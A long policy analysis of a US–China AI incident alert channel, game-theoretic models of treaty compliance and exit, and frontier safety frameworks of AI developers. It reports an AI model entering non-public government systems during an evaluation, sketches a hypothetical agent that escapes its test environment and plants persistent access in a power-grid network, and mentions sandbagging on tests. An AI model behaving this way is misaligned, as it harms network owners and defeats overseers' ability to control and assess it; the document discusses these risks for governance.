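Inspections can show whether a country is keeping an agreement, but they are much less useful in the hours after an AI system has broken into a foreign network, when the victim's government has to decide whether it is under attack. For those hours, governments need an incident channel, a direct line for warning each other of serious AI incidents. The United States and China agreed to create one in September 2026, but making it work will be harder than agreeing to it.

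### How a warning has to travel

A government can only pass on what it knows, so a warning depends on five steps:

1. Someone notices that an AI system has done something dangerous.
2. The company responsible tells its own government.
3. That government judges how serious the incident is.
4. It warns the other country.
5. The other country acts on the warning.

If each of the five steps worked 80% of the time, independently of the others, a warning would get through about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

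AI incidents can be hard to notice. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service during an internal training and evaluation exercise, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). OpenAI reported no evidence that anyone's individual records had been accessed. Because the exercise was internal, no customer could have spotted the problem, so detection was up to OpenAI's staff or the people running the Australian service. The developer of an open-weight model may never learn of an incident, since other people run copies on their own machines.

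In the United States, the second step is mostly voluntary. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute and the AI policy researcher Simon Hedlin write in a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper Delo that no federal law or regulation requires AI developers to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. Bills on incident reporting and on the oversight of advanced models have stalled in Congress. Some states require reports, but states have no alert line to Beijing. Under the White House accord on super intelligence, a voluntary agreement with leading AI companies, the companies promise to find and fix safety problems, but they have no duty to notify a regulator and no deadline. Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a government task force, is working on ways to report breaches and cyberattacks, though it has no regulatory powers. A company can still call an official,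 but it will probably consult its lawyers first if its agent may have committed a crime abroad.

The American government would also struggle to judge how severe an incident is. CAISSI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, has a budget of $15 million a year, while Britain's AI Security Institute has almost $90 million, according to Lee and Hedlin. Yet American developers released 59 notable models in 2025, and British developers released one.

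China's government has great power over technology companies but divides it among the Cyberspace Administration, the ministries for industry and for science, the National Development and Reform Commission (the economic planning agency) and others. No central agency handles AI safety. Lee and Hedlin add that some of these agencies lack technical skills, while many of the best experts work at private institutes that cannot demand a company's newest models or its internal logs. An official who heard about a runaway agent might therefore have the authority to stop it but not know how dangerous it was or which agency should warn the Americans.

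### How Washington and Beijing reached an agreement

American and Chinese officials held one round of government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. Talks resumed after Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, that summit and the September one together led to an agreement to improve communication about AI risks.

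On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). His proposal did not include chip export controls. Four days later, China's commerce ministry announced that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue under their existing trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

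The leaders then met in Washington. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, so the commitments rest only on the separate accounts that each government published in September. China's foreign ministry wrote that the leaders had agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and to hold a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November. The White House described much the same outcome but called the technology SI.

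Both governments quickly set limits on the agreement. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. When a journalist asked whether Beijing was moving towards Washington's narrower approach, China's foreign ministry spokesman replied that the UN should remain the main channel for governing AI, according to the Chinese service of Sputnik, a Russian state outlet.

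Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release, and that they were setting up a direct way to alert each other to serious incidents (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). EconoTimes points out that China's public summary did not mention testing before release.

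Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, on the sidelines of the APEC summit in Shenzhen. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China had objected. Xi nevertheless called for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump told Fox News that both leaders wanted to regulate AI for safety and would work together on sensible rules (udn's *川普稱與習近平對AI監管有共識 將合作制定安全規範*). This is hard to reconcile with his APEC speech against "globalist regulation", unless he accepts rules that the two leaders make between themselves.

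The Taiwanese news site udn also reported that the next formal session would be on 27 November (*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, 2026). No other outlet seems to have confirmed the date. By early December, there were no public reports that the session had taken place or that either government had used the channel. The leaders were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

### The understanding on military AI

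At the Shenzhen meeting, Trump and Xi also reached an unwritten understanding that humans must take part in military decisions. Bessent disclosed it to CNBC on 20 November (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). He added that AI should not authorise major military operations by itself. China's foreign ministry mentioned human control of AI in its account of the meeting but named no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. In November 2024, Xi and Biden had made a narrower agreement that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

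Bessent's version covers far more decisions, which makes it harder to define. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm each strike. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments define which decisions must stay in human hands. An officer who spent two seconds on each target a machine suggested and approved them all would arguably satisfy the understanding as Bessent described it. The other government could not tell, because a strike looks the same from outside however much thought went into it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

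| Point | Where it appears | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Regular AI dialogue | Both governments' September statements | Who takes part and what they discuss |
| Incident channel | Both governments' September statements | What triggers an alert, who receives it and what follows |
| Sharing methods for testing before release | Bessent's speech of 10 November | Whether China agrees |
| AI under human control | China's account of the November meeting | What control means in practice |
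| Humans in military decisions | Bessent's CNBC interview | Which decisions, and how much involvement |

### What the texts leave undefined

Neither the US nor China has defined what counts as an incident. The investor Stephen Wu asked AFP whether the term covers a stolen model, an intrusion that uses AI or a market crash (The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). Each would need a different kind of warning. Officials could describe an intrusion within hours but might need weeks to learn whether AI had caused a market crash. If a model had been stolen, the government receiving the warning might be the main suspect.

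Washington first proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan. The Medicare intrusion might not have qualified, although the same behaviour in a power company's network surely would have. If the threshold is too low, officials will receive so many alerts that they stop reading them carefully. But a threshold based on damage would be hard to apply early on, when nobody knows what the damage is. A better trigger would be an observable event, such as an AI agent entering another country's government or infrastructure systems without permission.

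The governments also haven't said who would answer an alert. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the September talks. That helped because they already met regularly about trade. But trade officials do not monitor computer networks at night, and a trade dispute could halt the AI talks too. The current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

After an alert, neither side has a published duty to reply, investigate or switch anything off. The researcher Christopher LaRoche argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria for giving notice and responding, one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive. That seems realistic, but the two governments could agree on a list of duty officers and a standard form for alerts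 sooner.

### What aviation and the nuclear hotline needed

A plane crash showed airlines the danger of keeping warnings to themselves. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew approaching the same airport had misunderstood the same instructions and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA's.

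The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began collecting reports of near misses, but pilots did not want to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which could not punish anyone, took over the job. NASA staff remove names before sharing the lessons, and the FAA normally waives penalties for pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days. The waiver does not cover accidents or crimes.

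In *Assuring Intelligence*, Nguyen proposes a similar voluntary system for AI. An independent board inside the Commerce Department would run it, separately from agencies that enforce the law, and Congress would have to protect reporting companies from liability. Independent researchers currently maintain the AI Incident Database, which recorded more than 360 incidents in 2025.

Protected reports would help companies avoid each other's mistakes, but they would be too slow for an alert line. In aviation, a separate rule requires airlines to notify accident investigators of a crash immediately. AI would need both kinds of reporting. A regulator could learn a lot from a report filed within the 15 days that Anthropic's June plan allows, but a government deciding whether to retaliate could not wait that long.

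During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive, so the following year the two governments set up a direct teleprinter line, the nuclear hotline. Each wrote in its own language, so that a hurried translator on the sending side could not distort a message, and operators tested the line every hour. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty* during the Six-Day War, President Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying to help the ship. Without the message, Soviet commanders might have thought that the United States was joining the war.

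The hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in 1963 was not enough on its own. In 1971 they agreed to notify each other immediately of accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incidents that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could lead to war. In 1987 they agreed to open centres that officers would staff day and night. It took them 24 years to settle roughly the three matters that the US–China texts leave open. Each government also owned its weapons, so unlike AI regulators, it did not need a company to tell it what had happened.

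A line is also useless if nobody answers it. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Contact between the two militaries has since improved. Their working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026, and officers discussed safety at sea and in the air in Shanghai later that month (Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026)). Kelly and colleagues want Washington and Beijing to also hold regular talks about AI, starting before the first AI crisis. Regular meetings would let the officials who send alerts get to know those who receive them.

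### One intrusion, with and without a channel

Suppose an American company is testing an agent overnight. The agent escapes the test environment and gets into the network of a company that runs part of China's power grid. It copies passwords and installs software that will let it return.

In the scenario without a channel between the governments, Chinese engineers are the first to detect the intrusion. The traffic comes from rented servers in several countries, and an agent that steals passwords and leaves itself a way back in looks like a foreign military preparing to cut the power. The company's staff discover the escape the next morning. No federal law requires them to report it, and they spend two days working out what the agent touched. During that time, China breaks into American grid operators' systems so that it can make a similar threat in return. American officials detect that intrusion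 and, because they don't know about the agent, think China acted first.

With a working channel, the company has to tell Washington within an hour of finding the escape. A duty officer sends Beijing the addresses the agent is using, the systems it is known to have entered and the time the company will shut it down. The grid operator blocks those addresses and checks whether the traffic stops when Washington said it would. This check matters because a government could invent a runaway agent to cover up a deliberate attack. Stopping on time would not prove innocence, since an attacker could do that too, but it would end the immediate danger and give Beijing a reason to wait. The company's logs could provide better evidence later, if it were willing to show them to China.

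Washington might still hesitate to send the alert. Doing so would reveal to China which weakness the agent had used, and American spies might be using the same one. Each government would have to decide in advance that avoiding a crisis matters more than keeping such access for its spies, because an hour is too short to settle the question.

The channel would work less well if the agent ran on an open-weight Chinese model and somebody in a third country had set it loose on an American hospital network. The developer could neither see the agent nor stop it, and Beijing might first hear of it from Washington. Chinese officials could use the channel to deny responsibility and pass on technical details about the model, but they could not shut the agent down either. The Chinese developer Z.ai and the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI are working on a framework that would address this problem before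 release, according to Lee and Hedlin. Developers could publish green-zone models in full, release yellow-zone models in stages to vetted researchers, and hold back red-zone models until a review was complete.

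## Why parties would comply, and how an agreement changes or ends

Inspections and alert lines help governments find out what others are doing, but they don't give anyone a reason to obey. A government deciding whether to keep its promises will weigh what it could gain by cheating against what it would lose if inspectors caught it. It will also consider whether its rivals are already cheating and whether it can lawfully leave the agreement if circumstances change.

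### When cheating pays

Suppose a government is considering a secret training run that the agreement forbids. Let G be its gain if nobody finds out, L its loss if somebody does, and p the probability of detection. On average, cheating pays only if

(1 − p)G > pL

A party therefore expects to lose by cheating once p exceeds G ÷ (G + L). With a gain of 10 and a loss of 30, the threshold is 0.25, so catching three in ten violations would be enough to deter cheating. If the loss were only 10, inspectors would have to catch more than half. Heavier penalties can make up for weak inspections, but only up to a point. If inspectors caught one violation in twenty, the loss would have to be more than 19 times the gain.

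Nobody can measure G for superintelligence. A government that expected permanent military dominance might put G at 1,000, and a loss of 30 would then deter that government only if the chance of detection were above 97 percent.

The formula also assumes that a cheat who gets caught keeps nothing. If inspectors discover the run after the model is finished, the government still has the model. Let k be the share of the gain that it keeps. Cheating then stops paying only when p exceeds

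G ÷ (L + (1 − k)G)

If the government keeps everything it gained by cheating (k = 1), the required probability of detection in the first example rises only slightly, from 0.25 to 0.33. But a powerful model might also help its owner withstand sanctions. If that reduced the loss from 30 to 8, cheating would be worthwhile even if detection were certain.

How quickly a cheat could build superintelligence therefore matters a great deal. Scher and colleagues call the time from starting such a project to completing it the breakout time. The halt they propose would let existing chips keep running under supervision, which shortens the breakout time. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might stretch it to a decade or more, but would also end services that people already use. Scher and colleagues judge that tracking chips works well enough to make this unnecessary. Aarne and Petrie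 argue in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) that an agreement is more stable if the first country to break it gains only a small advantage, and if staying in removes a large risk of catastrophe.

The formula also leaves out the fear of slowing down alone, which could lead even a willing government to cheat. Katzke and Futerman give a numerical example in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). Suppose American leaders think that building a superintelligence carries a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. They also think that if they don't build one, there is a 20 percent chance that China will, which they consider just as bad. Leaders who cared only about national survival would build it. An agreement that cut the chance of China building one to below 10 percent would reverse their decision, even if it imposed no penalties.

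### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Much of the argument about whether an agreement is possible concerns which of two games the AI race resembles. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. In a stag hunt, hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a rabbit alone, so a hunter should go after the stag if they trust the others to do the same and settle for a rabbit otherwise.

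In a prisoner's dilemma, an agreement needs a way to punish violations, because countries will otherwise break their promises. In a stag hunt, it mainly needs to make each country confident that the other is holding back.

People who want to race usually describe AI competition as a prisoner's dilemma. One of them, quoted in the forum post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, says that the winner takes all and that a treaty would be nearly impossible to enforce. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, made a similar case after a 2025 statement called for a ban on superintelligence. It argued that China would gain an enormous advantage if the United States stopped alone, noting that the head of Alibaba had just announced a plan to develop superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment.

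Katzke and Futerman think the race is a stag hunt. They illustrate it with these payoffs for one country:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 10 | 0 |
| Country races | 2 | 1 |

If the country believes its rival will hold back with probability q, it should hold back when 10q is greater than 2q + (1 − q), or when q is above one ninth. Because so little trust is needed, Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

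That conclusion depends heavily on the value of 2 assigned to racing while the rival holds back. If the value were 9, the country would hold back only if it were more than 50 percent sure that its rival would too. If it were 11, the country would race even if it were certain that its rival wouldn't, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also describe a stag hunt in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) and likewise assume that racing alone is worth less than joint restraint.

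Katzke and Futerman give several reasons for the low number. If spying works, the rival will steal the research and keep up. If it doesn't, the rival may attack data centres and chip factories before it falls permanently behind. The winner might also lose control of its system, or a few people in its own country might gain the power to stage a coup. These dangers are serious, but a leader who thinks they can be managed will use a higher number.

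*Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* (Babic and Wong, 2026) makes a weaker argument for the stag hunt. It points out that one country's use of an AI model doesn't stop another from using it, and that both gain from trade and from avoiding mistakes. This describes commercial AI well but hardly applies to a military advantage, which is valuable because the other side lacks it.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, set out when each description is right. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Let A be the value of building it first, B the value of coming second, and c the expected damage to both countries if either one cuts corners to go faster. Let x be a careful country's chance of still coming first when its rival speeds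 up. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and a stag hunt if c is larger. With A = 100, B = 40 and x = 0.3, the left side is 12. Countries that put the shared damage at 8 are in a prisoner's dilemma, and countries that put it at 20 are in a stag hunt. Even in the stag hunt, a country that expects its rival to speed up should do the same, because in this model it already faces the full damage and would only lose its chance of coming first.

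Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, drop that last assumption. In their model, the risk depends on how careful the winner is, so a country can reduce it by pausing while its rival races. They assume that a racing winner has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and they measure the cost of catastrophe against the value of winning safely, which they set at 1. For two equally capable countries, their formulas give these results:

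| Assumptions | Both race if the cost is below | Each pauses if it trusts the other | Each pauses whatever the other does if the cost is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything | 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | 8.9 |
| Same, but with more doubt about whether superintelligence is possible | 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Winner takes less | 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | 5.9 |

A government that took extinction seriously would surely put the cost above 8.9 and pause alone. No government has done so, which suggests that leaders doubt the 15 percent, don't think about the risk in this way, or care more about the next election than about the long run. Roussel and colleagues mention the last possibility. In their model, a country that pauses also keeps its usual chance of eventually winning safely. That fits a short pause better than a decades-long ban, under which nobody would win.

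The results are worse for unequal rivals. Suppose the leader has a 90 percent chance of winning when both countries behave the same way, and the harm from a catastrophe is 2. The leader should pause whatever its rival does, but the country behind should race, because the leader's pause gives it a chance to overtake. The country behind would pause only if it put the harm above about 3.7. China's models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, so an agreement may have to offer China greater benefits than it offers the United States, or threaten China with greater penalties.

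Roussel and colleagues think leaders are becoming more worried. Their evidence includes open letters, opinion polls, and the Biden administration's 2023 order requiring developers to share safety test results. But Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and his remark that "whoever wins AI wins" describes a prisoner's dilemma. Two of the seven researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2025 statement calling for a ban. Their paper had not been peer-reviewed when they posted it in May.

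The current American government probably sees the race as a prisoner's dilemma, but beliefs can change, and so can the payoffs. In Katzke and Futerman's table, an expected penalty that cut the value of racing alone from 11 to 8 would turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Penalties and trust therefore work together, since a penalty too small to deter a party determined to cheat may still reassure one that would cheat only for fear that others will.

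### What a government would lose

Research on verification often explains how to detect a breach but not how to respond to one. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open what should follow a breach, and the device designed by Cankaya and colleagues would only show inspectors that a record was false. Scher and colleagues propose starting with diplomacy, export controls, visa bans and economic sanctions, and letting members disrupt a dangerous project by other means if these fail.

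| Consequence | Who could impose it | How soon | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of chip supply | The United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea or Taiwan | An order within days, with full effects after months or years | Installed chips keep working |
| Loss of market access | National regulators or the EU | Days for an emergency order, a year or more for a formal listing | A military project doesn't need customers |
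| Sanctions | Individual governments, or the EU if all its members agree | Days or weeks | They also hurt the countries that impose them |
| Suspension of reciprocal limits | Any party | At once in an emergency, otherwise usually after three months' notice | The race resumes |
| Referral to the UN Security Council | Any UN member, or the body that runs the agreement | Days to refer, but possibly years to get a decision | Five countries have a veto |

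Governments can cut off chips quickly because they already have the legal powers. In August 2022 the United States told Nvidia that, effective immediately, it needed a licence to sell its best AI chips to China. But a country that had stockpiled enough chips for a forbidden training run could finish it before the shortage mattered. The loss of chips would hurt most over several years, as the country's remaining hardware became outdated.

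Regulators can also act within days against a foreign product. In January 2025 Italy's data-protection authority ordered a block on the Chinese app DeepSeek two days after asking how it handled personal data. A listing like the FATF's would be slower but would affect a whole economy. Either measure would pressure a government whose companies were selling AI abroad, but would have much less effect on one building a model in secret for its armed forces.

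The UN Security Council can act quickly when its permanent members agree. It imposed sanctions on Iraq four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990. But the United States and China can both veto its decisions, so a referral would be nearly useless against either of them. A referral would have more force against a smaller country that both wanted to stop.

The general law of treaties lets a country suspend an agreement when another party seriously breaks it. Suspension is the most natural penalty among equals, and perhaps the only one available to China if the United States cheated. Abraham and colleagues also modelled a race with many rounds, in which both countries speed up permanently once either cheats. This threat can keep both careful if caution benefits them more than racing does in the rounds before AGI, and if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any particular round. The threat weakens as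 AGI gets closer, because a country that expects to finish soon has little reason to worry about later rounds.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that the great powers would face only minor material penalties and so would comply mainly to protect their reputations. *The Manhattan Trap* treats strong enforcement as largely unnecessary because the prospect of war could be enough to deter leaders once they understand how dangerous a race would be. But that depends on everyone being rational and well informed, and leaders who feared the other side was about to win might attack first. The best-known supporter of strong enforcement is the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2023 that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Between two nuclear powers, that threat would be either not credible or very dangerous.

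Governments would do better to agree in advance on which evidence leads to which consequence. They could then suspend chip sales after a site refused an inspection, without first proving what was inside. If they argued about the standard of proof only after a breach, a large hidden site might finish its training run before they settled it.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would also require each country to penalise its own researchers and organisations for forbidden work. They cite the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which allowed fines and prison for disclosing nuclear secrets. They also want rewards for specialists, because a ban on research would put them out of work. A centre established in 1994 paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research so that they wouldn't sell their skills. Countries that complied would benefit too, since they could keep using their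 AI chips under supervision.

### How treaties end

A limit on AI training would have drawbacks for as long as it lasted, so governments will want to know how it ends. Finke looked for an answer in treaties on nuclear weapons, warships, biological weapons, climate change and the ozone layer. None specifies how its parties would know that it had achieved its purpose and was no longer needed. Their rules on ending mostly cover what happens when a country wants to leave before then.

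| Treaty | Duration | Notice needed to leave | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | At least until the end of 1936 | Two years | Japan gave notice in 1934 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | Six months | The United States left in 2002 |
| New START (2010) | Ten years, plus up to five | Three months | Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026 |
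| Paris Agreement (2015) | Unlimited | One year, after an initial three | The United States left, rejoined and left again |

Arms control treaties often let a country leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk. Leaving that decision to the country can lead to disputes. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many governments still don't accept that the withdrawal was valid.

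Even if an agreement has no exit clause, a country might be able to leave. Under the general law of treaties, it can normally do so only if all the other members consent, the parties intended to allow withdrawal, or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. It can also argue that circumstances have changed fundamentally in a way nobody foresaw. Finke thinks the most likely example for AI is a country outside the agreement getting close to overtaking its members. That would be hard to call unforeseen if the negotiators had already discussed it.

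### Conditions for raising the limit

Finke considers an agreement between NATO countries and China that caps training compute. He calls any event that would raise the cap a relaxation condition, and uses "termination condition" for one that would end the agreement entirely. He judges possible conditions by four criteria:

- accuracy: whether the condition is met only when the risks really have fallen, even if companies try to game it
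- verifiability: whether everyone can tell when it has been met
- sovereignty: whether a government that changes its mind still has a way out
- precedent: whether similar conditions have worked in earlier agreements.

He ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. The order assumes that governments fear AI roughly as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s and also expect large economic benefits from it. Governments that were less afraid would probably care more about sovereignty.

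| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relaxation at all | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
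| Conditions written later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

These grades are one researcher's judgement, and some are debatable. For example, he grades "no relaxation" as medium for precedent in his summary but calls it low in his discussion. His medium grade for the accuracy of "no incidents" also looks generous. As he says, a quiet period under strict limits shows little about what would happen without them. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could also cause an incident on purpose.

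A global project would let countries balance progress against safety without racing each other, but governments might never create one. If the limits could end only once a particular country joined the project, that country could keep them in force by refusing.

Preparedness covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with AI. It gets the only high grade for accuracy, but somebody has to decide how much is enough. Governments could ask a council of experts, but might disagree with its view of the risks. They could instead set technical problems for researchers to solve, such as proving mathematically that a system will not produce certain harmful outputs, though many developers doubt such proofs are possible. A practical test of resistance to misuse would be easier to run but could still mislead. In one case that Finke describes, testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make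 a protected system answer ten harmful requests, and none got answers to all ten. When the developers opened the test to the public, several people did within five days. A treaty that relied on the first test would have raised the limit too soon.

Finke therefore recommends that the limits take effect immediately and last five years, while a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing them safely. Its proposals would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society, and the parties would have to accept them. If they hadn't done so within the five years, they could extend the limits by two years or let the agreement end. Finke takes the idea from the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed countries to research and left the binding limits to the Montreal Protocol two years later. He puts the limits first because AI moves much faster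 than ozone depletion.

### Why four months' notice

Under Finke's plan, any party could leave after extraordinary events by giving four months' notice. He has in mind a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, that obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre for them. Members need to be free to respond before it catches up. According to figures he takes from Epoch AI, the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre is about four months, so a member that gave notice when construction began would be free of the limits by the time the site opened.

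Four months is a fairly short notice period for leaving a treaty. Of 86 international agreements in a study by Koremenos and Nau, only about 28 percent had a shorter one. A longer period would give the other parties more time to talk a country out of leaving or to prepare for its departure.

The four-month notice period depends on how large a data centre the limit implies. Finke assumes a limit close to what one American data centre now contributes to a frontier run. Under the much lower limit proposed by Scher and colleagues, an outsider could finish a run in about three days at a site of 10,000 chips, which it might rent instead of building. A member that had to wait four months could then fall behind. If members could reliably track chips around the world, they would have early warning of an outsider's run and could accept a longer notice period. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause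 if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, because he thinks such clauses have caused trouble in other treaties.

### Ending too early or too late

Ending limits too early could allow someone to train a dangerous model. Raising the limits in small steps would only partly reduce that risk, because lowering the cap again wouldn't remove a dangerous model already trained under the higher one. A fixed end date would also let companies spend years buying chips, hiring researchers and lobbying governments, then begin training as soon as the limits expired.

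Limits that last too long delay useful technology, including medical treatments, and lifting them later does not help people who died waiting. Such limits also put the agreement at risk. Finke argues that governments without a lawful way out are more likely to break the rules, and one open violation could persuade others to follow. Scher and colleagues want a long safety record before their proposed halt is lifted, but researchers might struggle to build one because the halt would forbid the more capable models they need to study.

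The most important choice may be whether the limits end or continue when the parties disagree. Under Finke's plan, the limits end unless the parties agree to extend them, so a government that wanted them to end could refuse. Letting the limits continue until the parties agreed to relax them would protect better against an early end, but it would let the most cautious government block everyone's progress. Finke suggests that a chosen group of parties could decide instead, which would help only if that group included both the United States and China.

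A compromise between these two defaults seems best. The limits could renew automatically every year or two, while any country could still leave with notice. To leave, a government would have to act publicly and accept the blame, which is harder than letting a deadline pass.

A compute cap can also weaken without anyone voting to change it. If algorithms keep improving at the threefold yearly rate that Scher and colleagues cite, in five years a training run of 10²⁴ operations would produce a model as capable as one that takes about 2.4 × 10²⁶ today. The organisation that sets the cap might therefore need to lower it over those years rather than raise it.

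## How companies and their teams design safeguards

A treaty could limit how much computing power companies use for training, but each company's staff would still decide how to test a model and how to keep people safe from it. Since 2023 the leading developers have set out how they make those decisions in frontier safety frameworks, policies that list dangerous capabilities and what the company will do when a model has them.

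### What a framework contains

The basic form is a company's promise to put certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delay the model if they aren't ready. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), whose author helped develop the idea, points out that people can agree on such a promise without agreeing on how soon the danger will arrive.

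To make the promise usable, a company has to specify the capabilities, a test for each, the safeguards for each level, who decides, and what happens when a safeguard isn't ready. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers all five. It tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A capability qualifies only if it creates a new and measurable risk of severe harm that would be immediate or irreversible. OpenAI defines severe harm as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or costing the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The attack on Hugging Face and the intrusion into Australia's Medicare statistics fell far below that threshold. OpenAI says that its other safety work covers smaller harms.

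Each kind of capability has two thresholds, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is High if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. It is Critical if it can do either of two things without step-by-step human help:

- find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems
- devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when somebody gives it only a general goal.

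When a model's cyber capabilities reach the High level, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse before releasing it, and against the model's own unwanted actions before using it widely inside the company. At the Critical level, it also needs safeguards during development, and it promises to "halt further development" until it has specified them.

OpenAI's staff test models with frequent automated evaluations and occasional deeper studies by experts. A model might do worse in a test than it would in real use, which researchers call sandbagging. If it does, the testers must work around this or assume the highest ability the model could plausibly have. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, then recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them.

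Some thresholds would be hard to notice in time. OpenAI would count AI self-improvement as Critical if, for several months, progress comparable to the step from its o1 model to o3 took about four weeks, a fifth of the time it took in 2024. If "several" means three, OpenAI could confirm this only after about three such steps. It would also count self-improvement as Critical if an AI agent outperformed human research scientists, which it might notice sooner.

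### Four frameworks compared

| Developer and document | Dangerous capabilities include | Levels | If safeguards aren't ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | High and Critical | Holds back release at High; halts development at Critical until it has specified safeguards |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (February 2026) | Chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research | Capability thresholds | No longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over rivals |
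| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research | Critical capability levels | Holds back general release until an internal body accepts the safety case |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory, Frontier AI Risk Management Framework (July 2025) | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation, deception, self-replication | Yellow lines and red lines | Suspends development, release or both beyond a red line |

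The four developers largely agree about which capabilities are dangerous, but differ more about what to do when they aren't ready for them. Shanghai AI Laboratory's rule is the simplest, but the laboratory is a state-backed research institute, so its framework may not show how commercial Chinese developers would behave. Z.ai, a commercial developer, is still working on its scheme of green, yellow and red zones.

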